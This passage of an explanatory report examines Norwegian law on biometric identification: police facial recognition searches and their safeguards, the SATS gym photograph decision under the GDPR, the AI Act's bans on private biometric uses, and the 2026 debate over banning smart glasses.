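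The ministry's main argument against court review of searches is that when the police have filmed someone secretly, a court has already reviewed the filming, so there is less need for an independent review of the search. KK-utvalget answered that reviewing how the police obtain material is different from reviewing how they use it. It added that assessing whether a search is proportionate requires considering the other measures against the same person. The ministry's argument does not apply to the kiosk case, because shops, drivers and a bus station made the recordings for their own purposes and no court has reviewed them.

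Court approval takes time, which matters if a robber is about to leave the country. The Finnish proposal therefore allows temporary decisions in urgent cases, which the police must then submit to a court. Finland had not settled the approval procedure by 10 July 2026, when its interior ministry asked for further opinions on it in *Begäran om kompletterande utlåtande* (2026). The Equality Ombud suggests that Norway could start by requiring court approval and perhaps let prosecutors approve searches later, once the technology is more mature and the police know its long-term effects. This order seems sensible because the police would have to show that the searches work well before the safeguard was relaxed.

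KK-utvalget, the Ombud and the press organisations also want the approval requirement in the Act itself. The ministry preferred to put it in the regulations because they already contain the detailed rules on data in criminal cases. But a later government could then weaken the requirement without asking the Storting.

### Prevention and the security service

The ministry concluded that it is "not entirely clear" whether the AI Act prohibits preventive use. The doubt is understandable, because one sentence in Article 26(10) limits every use to investigating a specific offence, while a later one accepts a link to a genuine and foreseeable threat of an offence. The ministry still chose not to restrict the purposes, so the police are left to interpret a rule meant to restrain them.

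Presseorganisasjonene want an express ban on preventive use, or at least want the ministry to take a position before the Storting considers the proposal. Tekna is most worried about PST, because preventive work has vague thresholds and the draft requires neither prior approval nor reports to Datatilsynet. The AI Act would not provide these safeguards for much of PST's work, since it leaves national security to the states. In its opinion on IP data, Datatilsynet expressed concern about expanding surveillance capacity, especially in preventive work.

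If PST has good reason to think that a particular man is planning a bombing, searching recordings for the people he meets could save lives, and a total ban would rule out that search. But preventive searches are harder to limit than searches after a crime. In the kiosk case, the time and place of the robbery help a prosecutor decide which recordings matter, whereas a general fear that someone may commit a crime doesn't narrow the search. Requiring a concrete threat and a court's approval would address much of the criticism while still allowing a search in the bombing case.

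### Errors and who bears them

The Equality Ombud's main concern is that facial recognition is still less accurate for ethnic minorities, particularly people with dark skin, and for women and some people with disabilities. It attributes this to unrepresentative data in development and testing. False matches have led to wrongful arrests in the United States. The Ombud thinks false matches in Norway are more likely to lead to burdensome investigations of innocent people than to wrongful convictions.

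The size of the problem depends on the system used, which the consultation paper does not describe. According to Tekna, the draft also lacks explicit requirements for documented accuracy, tests for bias or human checks of the results. Kripos already has specialists review every result, but this is its own practice, which the police could change. KK-utvalget wants the law to allow only specially qualified and appointed staff to run the searches, as the Criminal Procedure Act already requires when police secretly read data from suspects' devices.

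Even if error rates were the same for every group, some groups could still be misidentified more often. A search of the photo register can only misidentify people whose pictures are in it, so a group with more people in the register would receive more of the false matches. The Ombud notes that immigrants are overrepresented in certain types of crime, so using the technology mainly on those crimes would also expose some groups to it more than others.

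The Ombud therefore wants the police to report error rates, the groups most at risk of being misidentified and the offences involved. These reports would help but would probably undercount errors, since the police can count only the false matches they discover. Controlled tests on images of known people would give better figures, provided the images resemble those the police use.

### Since the consultation

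No bill on retrospective identification appears to have followed by early December 2026, but the Storting has considered a related bill on testing police systems with real data. The ministry consulted on an earlier version in Politiavdelingen's *Høring* (2024), and the government presented the bill in March 2026 as *Endringer i politiregisterloven og grenseloven mv* (Prop. 36 L).

Datatilsynet supported regulating such testing by law. It asked for as much openness as possible towards the people whose data the police use, and for adequate controls, particularly on data from covert methods. It also found it unclear whether the Personal Data Act or the Police Databases Act would apply. The bill resolves this by stating that the Police Databases Act also covers testing and development, but it does less to address the concern about covert data. It adds testing to the permitted uses of information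 from police interception of communications, and it lets the government set further rules on testing by regulation.

The bill would also let the police keep face images and fingerprints from border control for up to six months. They could use these only to develop and test border-control systems, and only if doing so with anonymous or fictitious data would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. They would have to store the data separately and restrict access to specially authorised staff.

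Justiskomiteen, the Storting's justice committee, unanimously recommended the legislative changes on 26 May 2026. A majority from the Progress Party, the Conservatives and the Christian Democrats added that AI offers great opportunities to recognise patterns, connections and similarities, and that more targeted and controlled use of information systems could improve intelligence and investigations. These parties would probably be open to a bill on retrospective identification. Testing on real police images could also produce the error rates the Ombud wants, if the police test for differences between groups and publish the results.

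## Private uses: shops, gyms, platforms and smart glasses

A shop or gym that wants to recognise faces must satisfy the GDPR, and Article 9 is the main obstacle. It cannot rely on a statute like section 7 of the Police Databases Act. Datatilsynet's proposed general ban would also cover private use. Few Norwegian decisions apply Article 9 to private face or fingerprint systems, so the clearest guides to how Datatilsynet would treat such a system are the regulation itself, the European guidelines, and a 2026 case about ordinary photographs at a chain of gyms.

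### When consent is free

For most businesses, explicit consent is the only Article 9 exception that fits. Companies usually justify using personal data by a contract or a legitimate interest, but those are legal bases under Article 6, and Article 9 has no equivalent for either. A shop that loses goods to thieves has a legitimate interest in catching them, but this alone does not allow it to scan faces.

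Consent is free only if people can refuse without losing something. If the only way into a gym is through gates that open when a camera recognises a member, a member who refuses loses access, so her consent is not free. She has a real choice if she can enter with a card instead, at the same price and during the same hours. The EDPB's 2019 guidelines on video devices require this kind of alternative, at no extra cost.

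In April 2026, Datatilsynet criticised the media group Schibsted for charging people 39 kroner a month to decline tracking, according to PPC Land's *Norway forces SATS to let gym members object to check in photos* (2026). That dispute was about advertising, but Datatilsynet would probably also object to a gym that charged extra for using the card gate.

Employees are in a weaker position than customers. An employee asked to clock in by fingerprint may worry about refusing, even when a card is available, because the employer decides their shifts and pay. Data protection authorities therefore rarely accept that an employee's consent is freely given.

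A second gate also does not help people who only walk past, because the camera scans them before anyone can ask for their consent. Walking past a sign on the door is not explicit consent. The gym can avoid the problem by pointing the camera at a narrow space and starting it only when a member scans a card. The system then performs verification, which Datatilsynet's sandbox project with Mobai also covered. A shop looking for known shoplifters cannot do this, because the people it wants to find will not volunteer to be scanned.

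Some shop systems only estimate a customer's age or sex to choose an advertisement. Under the EDPB's 2019 guidelines, Article 9 of the GDPR does not apply if the software makes no template that could single out an individual, but the rest of the GDPR still applies.

### The SATS case

SATS runs gyms in Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, and photographs its members at the front desk. Staff look at the photographs, and SATS did not use facial recognition or any other biometric analysis, so Article 9 did not apply. Datatilsynet's reasoning in the case is still relevant because the authority had to decide when a company needs to know its customers' faces at all.

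SATS had required photographs of its members since 2004, but it announced that from 11 August 2025 it would turn away members without one. Members open the door with a card or a QR code, and their picture then appears on a screen at reception. Datatilsynet handled 26 complaints, 19 of them forwarded by the Finnish authority. It led the case for all four countries because SATS has its main establishment in Norway. On 15 July 2026 it reprimanded the company for three breaches and ordered four changes, but did not fine it.

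SATS had told members that it needed the photographs to fulfil its contract with them. Under the GDPR, this legal basis applies only if the company cannot deliver the main service without the data. Datatilsynet considered gym access the main service, and SATS's answers showed that it could provide this without a picture. Staff did not check the photograph at every visit, and the company exempted some members, such as police officers and people with protected identities. Datatilsynet also pointed out that if a gym membership required photo identification, sellers of other personal services, such as season tickets for public transport, could claim the same.

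SATS replied that it would be providing a different service from the one agreed if other people could use a membership. PPC Land reports that Datatilsynet thought this relevant but not decisive, since the paying member still gets what she paid for when someone else sneaks in. This seems right, because the gym's owner is the one who loses from a shared membership. Preventing it is therefore in the company's interest, but not part of what it promised the member.

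Datatilsynet therefore found that legitimate interests were the correct legal basis. It agreed that SATS had good reasons to prevent misuse and keep its centres safe, and accepted that the alternatives SATS had considered, including biometric identifiers, seemed neither more effective nor less intrusive. SATS still has to document that it meets the conditions, and Datatilsynet did not declare the practice lawful.

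A legitimate interest can justify keeping a member's photograph for the receptionist, but not creating a facial recognition template to identify the member at the same gates. SATS would need members' explicit consent to do that and would have to offer another way in. Members could refuse without giving a reason.

Article 21 of the GDPR lets members object to being photographed when the company relies on legitimate interests, but they must give a reason relating to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. SATS had told members they could not opt out, though people in special cases could send a formal request with identification. One complainant avoided being photographed because of a stalker.

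Datatilsynet found that the exemptions were narrower than the right to object in Article 21, which is not limited to certain jobs or protected identities. It also said that a company may ask for identification only when it has reasonable doubt about who is objecting. It faulted SATS for rejecting objections because it considered its general practice necessary, when it should have weighed its reasons against the individual's. SATS worried that people trying to avoid identity checks would exploit a right to object. Datatilsynet replied that the company may ask for more detail but may not refuse an objection simply because the first message was brief.

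SATS had to correct its information, tell members about their right to object and answer every outstanding objection by 11 September 2026. It had revised its routines during the case, and it told the news agency NTB that it would explain better why it photographs members, according to Digi.no's *Datatilsynet irettesetter Sats for bildekrav* (2026). Because this was a cross-border case, SATS could challenge the decision only in court, which avoids the long wait at Personvernnemnda. Most members will probably still have to be photographed.

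### Social media and the AI Act's bans on private actors

The Storting asked for an inquiry into biometric data on social media, and the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance gave Datatilsynet an assignment covering six platforms. Datatilsynet replied in March 2025 that it had no power to collect the information on the ministry's behalf.

Datatilsynet had sound reasons to refuse. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a company to hand over information that the authority needs for its supervisory tasks, and a survey for a ministry is not one of them. If Datatilsynet used its powers to gather facts for the government, companies could reasonably question its independence. It could have opened its own case, but many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority would normally have led it. The refusal did leave the ministry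 without the Norwegian agency that knows this field best.

Anyone who copies enough public profile pictures can build a reference database for facial recognition. The AI Act bans this practice and two other biometric uses, in Article 5(1)(e) to (g), and the bans apply to private companies as well as public bodies:

- AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or from CCTV footage
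- AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation

Each ban has limits. The ban on untargeted scraping does not cover a company that collects pictures of one particular person. The ban on emotion recognition would cover software that scores how cheerful call-centre staff sound, but not a system that monitors a lorry driver for tiredness, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. This ban does not protect customers, so a shop could analyse their moods, subject to the rules on high-risk systems and a duty to inform them. The ban on categorisation does not mention age or sex, so it would not cover the advertising screen described above.

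None of these bans applies in Norway yet. They are more likely than the rules on police use to be included in the EEA Agreement, because limits on what companies may sell and use belong to the internal market. Datatilsynet has asked for full adoption of the Act, which would cover all three bans, but press accounts of its consultation response do not include a separate view on any of them.

Until then, Norway has to rely mainly on the GDPR. A company that scraped Norwegian profile pictures and turned them into searchable templates would almost certainly lack the explicit consent that Article 9 requires. Enforcing the law against it would be difficult, especially if it had no office in Europe.

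### Smart glasses and the bystander

Smart glasses look much like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, a microphone and often an AI assistant. With facial recognition, they would let a private individual identify strangers on the street.

Suppose a woman on a tram looks at a stranger and asks an app for his name. The app sends his picture to a server, which searches a face database and returns a name. She may not be breaking data protection law, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, stresses that this exemption is narrow. It covers sharing a video with a friend, but not posting it publicly or using smart glasses for work. Whether it covers looking up a stranger is debatable.

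The exemption does not cover the company behind the app. According to the EDPB, a provider that analyses the camera image to answer a question about the wearer's surroundings may be responsible for the processing. The provider should not rely on the wearer to inform the people nearby. It would also need an exception under Article 9, and the man on the tram has not consented. Similarly, the AI Act's obligations for users do not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity.

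The law is therefore fairly strict with the company and lenient with the wearer. But the man will probably never learn that anyone looked him up, so he cannot complain about either.

### From "existing rules" to a proposed ban

Datatilsynet published guidance on smart glasses in the summer of 2026. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* described it, together with a French action plan, as placing most of the responsibility on citizens. Wearers are expected to tell people when they are recording and avoid filming intimate situations, and everyone else is expected to stay alert. The advice is sensible, but it offers little protection against wearers who ignore it.

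In July, Datatilsynet's director, Line Coll, went further and called for a rapid review of whether Norway should regulate the glasses more strictly. She said Norway could consider halting sales until the review was finished, if there was legal authority to do so. She acknowledged that current rules apply to the glasses, but found it "a bit passive and reactive" to rely on those rules alone. Teknisk Ukeblad reported that Datatilsynet had not examined whether EEA law would let Norway ban the glasses.

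That was a significant gap in her proposal. The EEA Agreement generally prevents Norway from restricting imports of goods from other EEA countries unless it can show a good reason and the restriction is proportionate. Halting all sales would affect people who only want translations or directions, as well as blind people who use the glasses as an aid. A ban on using them in changing rooms would be much easier to defend. Coll's reference to legal authority suggests she knew that halting sales could be legally difficult.

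Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, stood by existing law and on 9 July ruled out a ban sought by the Socialist Left Party (SV), according to ABC Nyheter's *Tung* (2026). The Consumer Council disagreed and asked the authorities to examine a ban on both the glasses and this type of facial recognition, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Forbrukerrådet* (2026) reported.

Coll repeated her criticism on 12 August, saying that lawmakers had written the current rules with other challenges in mind and that the companies behind the glasses collect too much personal data. MLex's *Smart glasses need specific regulation, Norwegian privacy regulator says* (2026) pointed out that this contradicted a recent opinion piece by three ministers. According to Digi.no's *SV vil forby KI-briller*, SV began preparing a proposal in the Storting to ban the glasses, except those that count as assistive devices.

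Tung changed her position on 25 August. She now wanted an expert group to propose stricter rules, and she urged employers to decide whether to allow the glasses at work, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller*. CTV News' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses* quotes her statement that the rules could include a ban on features such as facial recognition of other people in public spaces. This is the closest the government has come to Datatilsynet's general ban, though Tung offered it only as an example and still did not want to ban the glasses themselves.

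She left the government in September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller* reported that her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, was willing to consider a ban on the glasses, with possible exceptions for blind people. On 5 October he announced that the government would propose a temporary ban in selected places while an expert group advised on permanent rules.

The places he had in mind include parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres, schools, kindergartens, playgrounds, health institutions and gyms with changing rooms. Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil ha midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller på utvalgte steder* (2026) adds that the government will consider including universities, and will exempt vulnerable groups and some socially useful purposes. The headline of Fortune's *Norway floats temporary but total ban on AI glasses* (2026) is therefore misleading.

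Micaelsen's plan and Tung's example address different problems. Micaelsen's plan would ban wearing the glasses on a beach whether or not they can recognise faces, but his list does not mention streets or public transport, so it would not stop the woman on the tram. A ban on the facial recognition feature would stop her but still allow secret filming on the beach. Datatilsynet's general ban resembles the second approach, which is one reason the government could adopt Micaelsen's plan in full without answering the 2025 request.

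Bans on smart glasses in particular places will also be hard to enforce, because a lifeguard or teacher may not be able to tell them from ordinary glasses. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, wants manufacturers to make recording obvious with strong LED lights, sounds, privacy alerts on smartphones or a distinctive design, according to Digi.no's *Smartbriller bør gjøre opptaket åpenbart* (2026). These measures would help less against facial recognition than against secret filming, because a light that shows the camera is on doesn't show whether an app is looking up someone's name.

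Some organisations have acted before any legislation. The bank DNB introduced its own restrictions because it feared that the glasses could capture customer information or confidential conversations. Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet ber kjedene stanse salget av KI-briller* (2026) reported that on 6 October the Consumer Council asked the optician chains to stop selling the glasses until the authorities had clarified whether they should be legal. A voluntary pause would largely avoid the EEA problem that Coll's proposal raised, but a chain that agreed could lose customers to chains that kept selling the glasses.

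Meta, which makes the best-known glasses, was "not particularly enthusiastic" about the Norwegian plan. Its product chief hoped the ban would take account of users who benefit greatly from the product, according to *Meta om norsk KI-brille-forbud* (Resvoll, 2026). The exemptions may partly address this concern, depending on how the government defines vulnerable groups. In late November the ban was still a proposal.

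The EU has not settled on an approach either. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a coordinated position, citing facial recognition and poor protection for bystanders. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, acknowledged the need for safeguards but said she was confident in existing EU rules. Tung held much the same view until August.

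EU member states support changes to the GDPR that could make it easier to train AI on recordings from the glasses. The changes would explicitly recognise legitimate interests as a basis for such training and remove an unconditional right to object. If the EU adopts them and they become part of the EEA Agreement, they will apply in Norway too. A bystander who wanted to object would then need a personal reason, much as a SATS member does, but unlike the member, she may not know that she has been recorded.
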